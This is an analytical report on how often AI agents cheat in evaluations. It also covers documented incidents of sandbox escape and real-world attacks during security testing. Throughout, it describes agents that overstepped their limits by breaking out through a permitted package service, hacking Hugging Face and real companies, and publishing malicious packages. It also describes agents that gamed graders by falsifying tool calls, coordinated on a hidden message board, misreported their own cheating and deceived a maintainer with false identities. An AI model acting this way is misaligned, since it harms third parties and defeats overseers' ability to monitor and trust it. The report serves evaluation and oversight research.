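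A limit of this kind also applies only to tasks similar to those tested. Thaman puts the upper limit at 1.3% for the two Claude models with no detected exploits. On harder versions of the tasks, with the same shortcuts available, the rules flagged 1.8% of evaluations for Sonnet 4.5 and 1.2% for Opus 4.5. Neither increase is statistically significant by itself, but none of the 13 models had a lower rate on the harder tasks.

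Thaman calls all the measured rates lower bounds because the log may be incomplete and a new kind of exploit may not match any rule. This is a reasonable warning about missed cases, but false positives inflate the rates. If 6% of the flags for DeepSeek-R1-Zero were wrong, its confirmed rate would be 13.1% instead of 13.9%. A figure is a lower bound on true cases only if someone has removed the false positives, as CAISI did.

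Human labels also contain mistakes. In the airline study, Kirgis and colleagues disagreed with the separate team at Amazon about nine of the 50 tasks. If two people label the same runs independently, the evaluator can at least see how often they disagree and which instructions they read differently.

### Can one language model check another?

One objection to reviewer models is that a transcript long enough to confuse an agent may also confuse the reviewer, so someone has to check the reviewer too. Kirgis and colleagues reply that reading is much easier than acting. A model that can't carry out thousands of connected steps may still recognise a particular behaviour in a fixed piece of text. They claim only that even imperfect labels provide useful information, not that log analysis solves evaluation.

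This is convincing for narrow questions. A reviewer model that flags a suspected walkthrough download can cite the relevant message, and a person can quickly check it, so no further model is needed to review the reviewer. Missed cases are harder to check because there is no cited message, but people can estimate how common they are by reading a sample of unflagged runs.

The reply is less convincing when the aim is to find out where an answer came from. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* altered the data so that it supported a different answer from the one in the key, then gave reviewer models shortened transcripts and the original key without mentioning the change. Claude Opus 5.5 preferred an agent that followed the altered data to one that didn't in only about 12% of comparisons, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 10%, with ties counted as half. Both models mostly rewarded agreement with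 the key.

The two reviewers' scores were also closely correlated, at 0.91, so an evaluator using the second to check the first would have been reassured. The results improved to 83% and 73% when the researchers told the reviewers that matching the key was not enough. CAISI's reviewers also see the intended solution and the original score, though they are looking for cheating rather than grading an analysis. Evaluators could use human labels to settle whether the extra information biases them, but a fourth reviewer model probably wouldn't be enough.

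## How often do models look for the answers, and how much does it raise their scores?

Once an evaluator has found the runs in which an agent looked for answers, they still have to work out how much those runs changed the score. The agent may have found nothing, or it may have found the answer to a task it would have solved anyway. The increase in the score is

increase = r × (a − b)

where r is the share of runs in which the agent retrieved an answer, a is the share of those runs that it passed, and b is the share it would have passed without the answer. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks, retrieves the answer in 10 of them and passes 9 of those 10. If it would have passed 6 of the 10 anyway, the lookups raised its score by 10% × (90% − 60%) = 3 points.

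A good log provides r and a, but not b. To estimate b, the evaluator has to run the same tasks again without access to the answers. Few studies do this, so most published figures cover only how often agents tried to get the answers.

### Attempts in AISI's cybersecurity tests

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) studies models' attempts to cheat. AISI counts an action as cheating if the model takes it as a shortcut to the goal and it is either outside the task's scope or against the rules. The label doesn't imply that the model meant to deceive anyone.

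The tests were capture-the-flag tasks in simulated environments, where the models were supposed to hack only the target. No prompt told them to cheat. A reviewer model read the reasoning and actions in each run, then labelled both the run and its individual actions. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* lists the rates from AISI's charts, and The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives the number of runs as 475 per model.

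| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

Together these come to about 261 of 2,375 runs, or 11%. The seven-run gap between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol could easily be chance, but the 30-run gap between GPT-5.4 and Claude Mythos Preview probably isn't, at least if the runs were independent.

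AISI found no clear link between how capable a model is and how often it looks for the answers, and thinks the details of each model's training matter more. But NIST, the US standards agency that CAISI belongs to, describes an experiment in which more capable models generally cheated more. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic made versions of common benchmarks that no model could solve honestly. The two results may be compatible, because AISI compared five recent models from two companies, a narrow range of capability, and on an impossible task the model best at finding a way around it has an advantage.

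AISI's rates include much more than looking for answers. Some models searched the internet for solutions or checked whether the evaluation software exposed them. Others attacked systems that were not the target, including the one running their own code. According to The Decoder, the GPT models mostly attacked other systems and searched the internet, while the Claude models more often bypassed sandbox restrictions. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate of internet searches for solutions, but AISI's 12.6% figure for the model still overstates how often it looked for an answer.

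AISI's post doesn't give the network policy for the tests. At least some of the sandboxes must have had outbound access, since models searched the web from them. If others had none, the rate of web searches among runs with access would be higher than the overall figure. In one run, a faulty configuration had made the task impossible, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure. This set off a security alert but did no damage.

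### Why AISI calls its rates lower bounds

AISI revised the reviewer model several times to reduce false alarms, then estimated how many cases it missed by testing it on cheating that people had found by hand. AISI describes the rates as lower-bound estimates because the reviewer may still miss some cases. But false alarms could outnumber missed cases, as with Thaman's rates, and the post gives neither error rate.

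If 90% of the 261 flagged runs were flagged correctly and the reviewer model found 80% of all real cases, the true number would be 261 × 0.9 / 0.8 ≈ 294 runs, or 12.4%. If only 70% were flagged correctly and the reviewer found 90% of the real cases, the true number would be 203 runs, or 8.5%, which is below the published figure.

AISI also asked the models whether they had done anything prohibited or suspicious. The models didn't reliably mention their attempts, and described them as wrong less than half the time. Some acknowledged an attempt but said the rules allowed it, perhaps because they had misunderstood them. An evaluator who relied on these answers would miss many cases.

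The models' written reasoning was no more dependable. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning for the relevant action in 87% of its cheating cases. The model varies how much reasoning it writes for each action and often writes none, so this isn't good evidence of concealment. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of the unauthorised action in 40% of cases. In other cases, a model's reasoning included the question of whether an action would be cheating, and the model then took that action. AISI left GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of this part because it didn't have full access to their reasoning.

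None of this shows how much the attempts would have raised the scores. AISI's staff read transcripts by hand before publishing capability results, and the institute says that, to the best of its knowledge, no model has cheated successfully in the results it reports. In the worst case, if nobody had checked and every attempt had produced a pass that the model couldn't have earned, GPT-5.6 Sol would have gained 12.6 points. The real gain would probably be much smaller, because attempts can fail and the model must have been able to solve some of the tasks itself. Checking also delays results, and METR's evaluation of the same model was badly affected.

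### A search tool that nearly doubled a score

In *CTFusion*, Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) studied NYU CTF Bench, an older benchmark whose solutions are easy to find. Its security problems come from competitions held between 2017 and 2023, and competitors have since published explanations of many of them. The researchers ran an existing agent, D-CIPHER, on 180 of the problems with GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model had up to three attempts at a problem, with about $3 to spend on each, and one success counted as solving it.

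Across the three models, the original agent solved 68 of 540 problems (12.59%), and a version with a web search tool solved 130 (24.07%).

Lee and colleagues found 71 cheating attempts in the logs of the web-enabled agent. The agent copied the answer string from an outside source in 63 of them and used a published explanation in the other 8. In one case, which closely resembles the cyclecounts download, the agent installed nyuctf, a Python package published by the benchmark's developers, loaded the problem it was working on and printed the answer string.

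Not all of the 11.5-point gain can be attributed to cheating, because the search tool also has honest uses. On a problem called "target_practice", the agent looked up general techniques for attacking programs and applied them to the file it had been given, though the original agent also solved that problem without searching. The researchers had also changed the prompt. In the version for attacks on compiled programs, the agent's plan had to begin with a web search, and the sample plan suggested researching "techniques and solutions". Lee and colleagues defend the compulsory search by saying that human competitors start the same way. That is fair, but an agent told to look for solutions will presumably find more of them than one that merely has a search tool.

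The count of 71 attempts also doesn't show how much they raised the score. If every attempt had led to a separate success that the agent couldn't have achieved honestly, the agent would have solved only 59 of the 540 problems (10.9%) without them, fewer than the original agent solved with no search tool. This is possible, but it seems more likely that the agent could have solved some of those problems itself, or that several attempts concerned the same problem.

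### What "preventing cheating" meant

The same paper reports that when the researchers prevented cheating, GPT-4.1's score fell from 14.44% to 9.44% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 12.78% to 10.00%. These figures come from a different experiment, so they can't be used as the missing b in the formula. The researchers took the original agent, which had no search tool, and instructed it to rely on its own reasoning and not to use "any pre-trained knowledge or direct information about this assignment".

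A model told not to use memorised solutions may use them anyway, or it may avoid legitimate methods because it learned them in training too. The comparison therefore reflects memory and instruction-following more than looking up answers. It is also small. GPT-4.1 went from 26 solved problems to 17 and Gemini from 23 to 18, and some of that drop could be ordinary variation between runs.

For a third comparison, Lee and colleagues used five competitions that were still in progress. Nobody had published solutions to these problems, so the agents couldn't have found or memorised them. The average success rate was 6.3%, compared with 14.4% on the old benchmark. Both averages include a second agent, EnIGMA, and neither agent had the added search tool. The live problems may simply have been harder, since the competition community's ratings, a rough guide to difficulty, average 39.64 for the live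 events and 31.64 for the old ones. Lee and colleagues call their analysis suggestive rather than conclusive.

So none of the three comparisons isolates the effect of looking up answers. That would have required keeping the search tool and prompt unchanged and blocking only the pages that contained solutions.

### Running the test again with the answers blocked

In *Glasseek*, Pang, Su and colleagues (2026) tested five openly available search agents on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 difficult web-search questions. They first gave the agents unrestricted web access, then measured the effect of adding safeguards. The safeguards blocked dataset pages on Hugging Face (a website where researchers share models and datasets), code repositories on GitHub, and any web address containing the benchmark's name. They also filtered search queries and results, and restricted the agents' access to local files.

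The researchers identified leaks in two stages. They first used fixed patterns to find requests to benchmark-related sites, then had a reviewer model check whether the returned content closely matched the question. A run counted as a leak only if both stages flagged it.

| Agent | Runs with a leak | Accuracy in those runs, open web | Same questions, safeguards on | Overall accuracy, open web | Overall accuracy, safeguards on |
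|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents-A1 | 11.2% | 91.6% | 46.5% | 63.4% | 58.3% |
| XYZ-Aquila-mini | 9.3% | 89.1% | 62.2% | 68.6% | 65.9% |
| BigBang-V1 | 4.8% | 86.9% | 75.4% | 70.2% | 69.6% |
| Apodex-mini | 3.3% | 81.0% | 76.2% | 64.2% | 64.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.1% | 77.8% | 51.9% | 71.3% | 70.8% |

These columns give r, a and b. For Agents-A1, the increase is 11.2% × (91.6% − 46.5%) ≈ 5.1 points, which matches the difference in overall accuracy. It had leaks on about 142 questions, and it answered 130 of those correctly without the safeguards and 66 with them.

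Apodex-mini found leaks more often than DeepSeek-V4-Flash but gained less from them. It answered about 34 of its 42 affected questions correctly with the leaks and 32 without. An evaluator who knew only the leak rates would have expected Apodex-mini's score to be more inflated than DeepSeek-V4-Flash's.

The safeguards also changed the ranking. Agents-A1 scored 63.4% on the open web but 58.3% with the safeguards on, while Glasseeker-9B, the researchers' own model, scored 61.6% with them on. Pang and colleagues benefit from this change, but they have released their code and safeguards, so others can check it. NIST points out that when some models use a loophole, comparisons penalise those that keep to the intent of the task.

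Some of the measured drop may be due to chance, because an agent that answers a question correctly once may fail the second time even if nothing has changed. Rerunning the affected questions on the open web would have measured this, but the paper reports no such control. Chance could easily explain a change of two questions for Apodex-mini, but not a change of 64 for Agents-A1. The safeguards may also have lowered scores by blocking some pages with legitimate evidence.

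The paper is also unclear about whether its leak rates include failed attempts. The text requires the returned content to match the question, but the table caption describes the rate as the share of runs *attempting* to access benchmark material. If the text is correct, attempts were probably more common than the rates suggest.

Even when every leak is blocked, some of a model's score may come from memory. Pang and colleagues asked models the BrowseComp questions without access to the web or local files. GPT-5.5 answered up to 28% correctly, while a group of open models averaged 1.5%. A model that already suspects the answer can use its searches just to confirm it, which makes the score a weaker measure of how well it finds information.

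### Small corrections and an uncertain 15%

Anthropic corrected its BrowseComp results for Claude Opus 4.6 after improving its method of detecting leaks. In the multi-agent configuration, the new method flagged 11 questions that the model had solved in an unintended way. Anthropic blocked the sources of the leaks and reran those questions, and the model still got 8 right. The score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

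That is a change of three questions. If Anthropic had counted all 11 as failures, the score would have fallen by 0.87 points instead of 0.24. It did use this stricter method for the single-agent configuration, marking three newly found cases as incorrect without rerunning them. That score also fell by 0.24 points, from 83.97% to 83.73%. The three cases could have added at most that much, because the model might have solved some of them honestly.

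Scale AI, a company that evaluates models, found a much larger effect in an earlier study. According to NIST's summary, models used search tools to look up answers to the benchmarks they were working on, and blocking Hugging Face reduced their performance by about 15%. NIST doesn't say which questions this figure covers, or whether it is in percentage points or a proportion of the original score.

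A 15-point drop in accuracy over a whole benchmark would mean that a large part of the original result came from lookups. But if the drop occurred only on questions where the models had found leaked answers, and those were, say, 3% of the total, the overall score would have changed by less than half a point. The 15% figure therefore shouldn't appear beside the overall drops on BrowseComp as if it measured the same thing.

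### Answers found, and answers waiting to be found

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) describes agent runs on a larger scale but includes less about the effect on scores. The group ran nine models on nine benchmarks, for a total of 21,730 runs that cost about $40,000. On AssistantBench, where agents do research tasks with a web browser, they found eight cases in which an agent had located the official answer, either in the benchmark's dataset on Hugging Face or in a paper online.

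The researchers used Docent to look for shortcuts in 1,634 transcripts from AssistantBench and two other benchmarks. All eight cases of models looking up answers came from AssistantBench, so the rate is eight divided by the number of AssistantBench transcripts searched. Dividing by 21,730 instead, which gives 0.04%, would be wrong. The researchers checked a sample of the flagged logs by hand, so the count may miss some cases. They don't report how the eight lookups changed any model's score.

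Another leak in the same project came from the scaffold, not from an agent looking for answers. A standard scaffold for the τ-Bench airline tasks included worked examples in its prompt, and some of these were actual tasks from the benchmark. Kapoor and colleagues found this in the logs after they had paid for the runs, and they left the results out.

*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) measures how many benchmark answers are available to agents that search the web at length before they answer. Every benchmark in the study had some questions whose answers such an agent could find online, and for MedMCQA, an early set of medical questions, the share was nearly a quarter. This share limits how much lookups can raise a score. If an agent could find answers to 25% of the questions and would have got 80% of those right anyway, looking them all up would add 25% × 20% = 5 points.

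### Comparing the studies

| Source | Test and models | Outside access | Detector | How common | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Cybersecurity tasks, 5 models, 475 runs each | Policy not stated, some web access | Reviewer model | Attempted cheating of all kinds in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs | Not given |
| Lee and colleagues | 180 security problems, 3 models, up to 3 attempts each | Web search | Review of logs | 71 attempts, number of runs not given | Not isolated |
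| Pang and colleagues | BrowseComp, 5 agents | Open web, then with safeguards | Fixed patterns and a reviewer model | Leaks in 2.1% to 11.2% of runs | 0.1 to 5.1 points |
| Anthropic | BrowseComp, Claude Opus 4.6, several agents together | Web with a blocklist | Automated detection | 11 unintended solutions | 0.24 points |
| Kapoor and colleagues | AssistantBench | Web browser | Docent, with some manual checks | 8 answers found | Not given |
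| Scale AI, according to NIST | Models with search tools | Web, with and without Hugging Face | Not stated | Not given | About 15%, basis unclear |

The rates in this table count different things, so they don't show that AISI's models cheat more than the BrowseComp agents. For example, suppose a hypothetical agent passes 200 of 1,000 runs. If it looks for answers in 100 runs, finds them in 20 and passes 10 because of what it found, an evaluator could correctly report a rate of 10% (attempts), 2% (answers found), 1% (undeserved passes) or 5% (undeserved passes as a share of all passes). This partly explains why CAISI's 0.3% for Cybench and the ASAP audit's 0.07% are so far below AISI's figures.

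What an agent can access also affects how often it looks for or finds the answers. BrowseComp requires agents to search the web, so one that searches for a distinctive phrase from the question may come across a page of leaked answers by accident. An agent in a security exercise has to leave its environment to reach them, which is usually a more deliberate step. In a sandbox with no network, an agent may try once, get an error and carry on, or it may never try.

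The models also differ in age and training. Lee and colleagues used models from 2024 and 2025, and the ASAP audit used base models. If AISI is right that training shapes this behaviour more than capability does, the rate for one model is a poor predictor of the rate for another, even from the same company.

### More calls, more opportunities

Suppose that at every tool call there is a constant chance of 0.05% that the agent looks for an answer, and that each call is independent of the others. The chance of at least one attempt in a run of n calls is then

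1 − (1 − 0.0005)ⁿ

This gives about a 1% chance of at least one attempt in a run of 20 calls and 22% in a run of 500. An evaluator who raised the budget from 20 calls to 500 would find over twenty times as many runs with an attempt, even though the chance of an attempt at each call had not changed.

The same calculation can turn a rate per run into a chance per call. If GPT-5.6 Sol had made 20 calls in each of AISI's runs, its 12.6% rate per run would mean a chance of about 0.67% per call. With 200 calls per run, it would mean about 0.07%. AISI's post doesn't give the number of calls per run, so it is unclear which figure is closer.

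Real attempts are unlikely to be independent, because an agent whose first download fails may immediately try four other sites. With a 0.05% chance per call, a run of 500 calls would contain 0.25 attempts on average. If attempts were independent, 22% of runs would contain at least one, but only 5% would if attempts always came in groups of five and the average stayed the same.

Models are probably also more likely to look for the answers when they are stuck. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption* reports that in two of the 1,266 BrowseComp tasks, the model worked out that it was being tested, identified the benchmark and decrypted the answer key. It first searched honestly for around 30 million tokens, so a smaller budget would have ended the run before it turned to the answer key. If such behaviour mostly appears late in difficult runs,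 a test with short runs could miss it almost entirely. Evaluators could check for this by reporting attempts per thousand tool calls separately for the early and late parts of their runs.

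## What did the logs show when agents under test reached real systems?

In July 2026, agents stuck on difficult security tasks at OpenAI broke into the systems of the dataset-sharing site Hugging Face. By early August, Anthropic and AISI had also found agents in their own cybersecurity tests acting against real organisations. OpenAI's agents broke out of their sandboxes, Anthropic's used an internet connection left open by mistake, and AISI's had permission to be online. All three organisations kept detailed logs, but they discovered the activity three days to seven months after it began.

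### A way out through a permitted service

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a flaw in a program to obtain an answer string. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. But they could install software from Artifactory, a package service hosted by OpenAI, which could fetch packages from the internet. OpenAI ran the models without the safeguards it uses in its public products because it wanted to measure their full abilities.

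The agents turned the package service into a message board and a route to the internet, partly by exploiting flaws that nobody had known about. A technical report from OpenAI supplies most of the dates:

| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What people noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | In a training run, one left a note on the package service asking others for a missing file | |
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the service | Around this time, an internal team saw messages and forbidden internet access |
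| 26–27 June | Gained administrator access to the service and scanned the research network | An alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, which they allowed to continue |
| 4–5 July | Used the service so heavily that it failed | OpenAI opened a security incident and began to rebuild the service, which wiped the message board |
| 7–8 July | Regained internet access and started a new board | OpenAI had resumed its cybersecurity evaluations |
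| 11–13 July | Ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories | Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July |
| 16 July | | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion |
| 19–20 July | Gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | An alert about unusual account activity led OpenAI to the agents and then to Hugging Face |
| 21 July | | OpenAI disclosed its involvement |

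The alert on 27 June came two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. The staff who responded identified the evaluation responsible and found that its agents were using the package service as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. When the service failed a week later, the leaders of the response didn't know the board existed or how much its messages mattered, according to OpenAI. They had the service repaired and the evaluations resumed, and the agents were back on the internet within about a day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

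### Matching two logs of the same attack

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did, but it couldn't tell whose agents were responsible. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events without learning which model was behind them. OpenAI had the agents' transcripts but wasn't looking for an attack on Hugging Face in them. It contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to find out whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's own data.

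Three days later, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on another outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials while responding to the intrusion. Its investigators had also found the name of OpenAI's package server and the same outside account. These matches linked the effects recorded at Hugging Face to the prompts, commands and reasoning recorded at OpenAI.

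### What METR concluded about motive

OpenAI let two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems, spend six days at its offices examining the agents' behaviour. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), covers 26 June to 13 July but draws almost entirely on data from 7 July onwards. The three investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' reasoning, and a copy of the main message board. The board held more than 70,000 messages and files, spread over 1.2 million entries because agents had split large files into many pieces.

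About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% took part. That rate applies only to agents that had found the board, and most of the tens of thousands OpenAI had launched never found it.

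Within hours of starting the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct answer string for any ExploitGym task. But they had also read the benchmark's paper, which led them to believe that the grader would check their transcripts and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended flaw. They spent days trying to deceive this check, but OpenAI's version of the grader didn't include it, so they could have passed by submitting the strings.

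METR concludes that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the grader worked. The agents were trying to find records of other ExploitGym runs on Hugging Face. OpenAI's account differs somewhat, describing attempts to look up solutions online as "a primary driver" of the incident.

Both accounts could be right about different stages. On 9 July, one agent searched an outside application for a possible solution from an earlier run. By the time of the main attack, many agents were confident that their tasks were impossible, so they had little reason to look for a genuine solution. METR's explanation seems more convincing for that stage. If it is right, removing published answers from the internet would have done little to stop an agent that already had the answer and was concerned about the grader.

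Some of the tasks really were impossible. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be exploited through the intended flaw. In OpenAI's own tests before the incident, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as any other:

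(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

OpenAI also found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to use the board. This supports the suspicion that agents look for forbidden routes late in difficult runs, though it doesn't separate the effect of being stuck from that of having more time.

The transcripts contain many signs that agents knew they were exceeding their task. One agent wrote in its reasoning that it should not harm real infrastructure, and paused. Another then posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and continued. Some agents read the same board and refused to take part. Investigators need the board as well as the transcript to understand such a case, because the order to proceed came from a different run. METR relied heavily on tracing messages to the agents that wrote and read them.

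### Gaps in a nearly complete log

To check how much of the board's activity its data covered, METR chose 100 messages at random and looked for the actions that had produced them. It estimates that the agents in its dataset accounted for well over 95% of the activity, but that their transcripts contained only a little over 90% of it. Sandbox resets had erased parts of the record, and some transcripts apparently ended early. The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, so METR estimated them and checked its method against exact times for 20 tool calls.

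Agents falsified tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts, so that the recorded command was not the one that ran. They were looking for a way to convince the grader that they had obtained an answer string properly. Every case METR found was a small, obvious test, with the preparations visible in the transcript. METR can't rule out subtler falsification, which would have been harder to find.

OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. But METR found altered results in transcripts that OpenAI had supplied, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's report unless the graders and monitors used a different record. Either way, storing the transcript outside the sandbox isn't enough, because the harness will still store a false result that comes out of the sandbox. A separate record of which programs ran could expose the false result,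 if the agent can't control that record.

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, so METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, with about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. The model produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, but it made mistakes. It left a large amount of data out of a draft figure, which METR didn't notice for some time, and it invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

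The reviewer also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. One agent had proposed a malicious change to a private codebase under a harmless description, and the reviewer's summary didn't make the deception clear. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, so METR couldn't rule out that its reviewer was protecting other agents, although it found no specific case of this. The number of messages comes fairly directly from the copied board, but the conclusions about agents' goals depend more on the reviewer's readings. METR checked what it could by hand and says that people couldn't have done the same work in the time available.

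### Why OpenAI's monitors missed it

OpenAI already had monitors that read models' reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it didn't run them on these evaluations. The company says its current monitors would have caught the initial activity and alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

This probably makes the monitors look better than they would have been in July, because OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring for this type of behaviour. METR's investigation didn't cover the safeguards, so it offers no independent check. An earlier alert might also have had the same result as the one on 27 June.

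OpenAI stopped ExploitGym on 20 July and later removed the package service from the research environment where the agents had run. It now requires untrusted code to run in virtual machines, with separate network controls in the sandbox and the surrounding infrastructure. It has also extended its monitoring of reasoning to all evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools.

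### Told there was no internet

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. In six of those runs, Claude broke into real systems belonging to three organisations.

All six runs were capture-the-flag tasks in environments from Irregular, a company that builds and helps run cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic's prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation and had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open. A prompt has no effect on network settings, so what it says about them can be wrong. Trying to connect from the sandbox beforehand would have revealed the error.

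The prompt also affected how Claude interpreted what it found. Security exercises often contain realistic companies and servers, so a model that believes it is offline has some reason to treat a real website as part of the test.

In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't reach its fictional target, but a real company's website used the same name. The model broke into the company's systems, took credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of real data. According to its reasoning, it eventually recognised in all four runs that the system was real, but in two of them it decided that the company must be part of the exercise. It didn't stop the attack in any of the runs.

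In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on the public Python package index. Early on, it had reasoned that this would be a real attack if the internet connection was real. It then persuaded itself that the environment was staged, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one that belonged to a security company. Claude used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure.

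In the sixth run, a research model that Anthropic was testing internally scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real and unrelated to the task.

These six runs were about one in 23,500 of the 141,006 reviewed. That rate is a poor guide to the harm, because the single run by Mythos 5 affected 15 systems. It also doesn't measure how often a model will attack when a real target is available, since most of the runs may never have come across one.

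Anthropic considers the incidents closer to a failure of the harness and how it was operated than of the models' values. That is a persuasive explanation of how Claude reached the companies, but a less persuasive one of why Opus 4.7 continued in the four runs where it recognised a real system. The newest model was the only one to stop, which is encouraging, but each model faced a different situation, and Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from three incidents.

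### The incidents nobody had noticed

The earliest of the three incidents happened in April. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, stopped all cybersecurity evaluations that day and had identified all three incidents by the next day. On 27 July, it notified Irregular and tried to notify the affected organisations. The two it reached had not detected anything, and it was still trying to contact the third when it published its account. The package index had automatically removed the malicious package, but the removal didn't alert Anthropic to the run that had produced it.

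The information had therefore been in the transcripts for up to three months. Anthropic says it could have found the problem sooner with real-time monitoring or a more thorough review of the transcripts and network logs. It plans to monitor its evaluations continuously and check its suppliers' environments more rigorously.

In a later assessment, Anthropic reports that the July review missed a set of transcripts from runs that also turned out to have internet access. It found them in August while gathering material for METR, and they contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* quotes the assessment as saying that a misconfiguration had again allowed access to the open internet. A review that begins with a list of environments believed to have internet access repeats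 any mistakes in that list, so it can miss misconfigured runs.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as public addresses, flagged 9.2 million, or 1.9%. Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents again.

Finding all four is only weak evidence that the search misses few incidents. A search that finds only 47% of incidents would still have about a 5% chance of finding all four (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). Anthropic also knew about these four beforehand, so a new type of incident might be harder to find.

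Dubach writes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI later said other incidents involving Irregular and AISI were separate from the attack on Hugging Face.

### An open connection at AISI

AISI had deliberately turned on internet access because the agents needed to download tools and AISI wanted them to have the resources of a capable human attacker. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI was comparing two simulated networks by giving seven models a security challenge on them, across 122 runs. It had also turned off the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

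In 10 runs, agents took 19 actions against real people or organisations without AISI's authorisation. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, across 9 of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2, both in one of its 35 runs (3%).

The gap is large, but the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. Most of the actions came from a single agent's sustained effort, so the 21% figure may reflect that agent's influence on later runs more than Mythos 5's usual behaviour.

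In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It created false identities to pressure the project's maintainer. When someone publicly questioned the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no evidence that any of the 19 actions caused real harm.

The agents reached the outside world through a connection that AISI had given them, then used it in ways AISI hadn't expected. The sandbox kept them separate from AISI's internal systems, as intended, and no agent escaped it or attacked those systems. AISI had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people or to limit their use of the internet, because it hadn't thought such instructions necessary for models with safety training.

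An error in the task prompt may also have contributed. In some runs, it led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. But AISI saw the same behaviour in runs where the agent had all the instructions it needed, so the error can't be the whole explanation.

The activity began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring detected data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. The evaluation team started reading the agent's activity within minutes and found the malicious code. AISI ended all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert.

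AISI was lucky that the agent used Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub. The same activity over an ordinary connection might not have looked unusual on a system that was allowed to use the internet.

AISI has since said that evaluators must justify internet access for each evaluation instead of granting it by default. It is building narrower controls for its simulated networks, real-time monitoring of runs, and checks that each task has a legitimate solution. It had also scanned about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Anthropic is analysing this incident alongside its own, and its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* mentions plans for an independent review with METR.

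### Why the logs didn't stop the agents

| Case | Intended access | Actual access | Delay before the tester noticed | What led to the discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Package service | Internet, through flaws in that service | 8 days from the start of the attack on Hugging Face | Alert about unusual account activity |
| Anthropic, first three incidents | None | Open internet | Up to about 3 months | Review of old transcripts |
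| Anthropic, fourth incident | None | Open internet | About 7 months | Transcripts gathered for METR |
| AISI | Open internet | Open internet | 3 days | Alert about data leaving through Tor |

Anthropic's incidents should have been the easiest to detect. Its agents weren't meant to have internet access, so a single successful connection to an outside address would have revealed the error, whatever the agent was doing.

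At OpenAI, the same rule could have missed the problem, because the agents sent their requests to a package service they were allowed to use, and that service then contacted the internet. To detect this, an evaluator would have had to compare what the agents sent to the service with what the service sent out.

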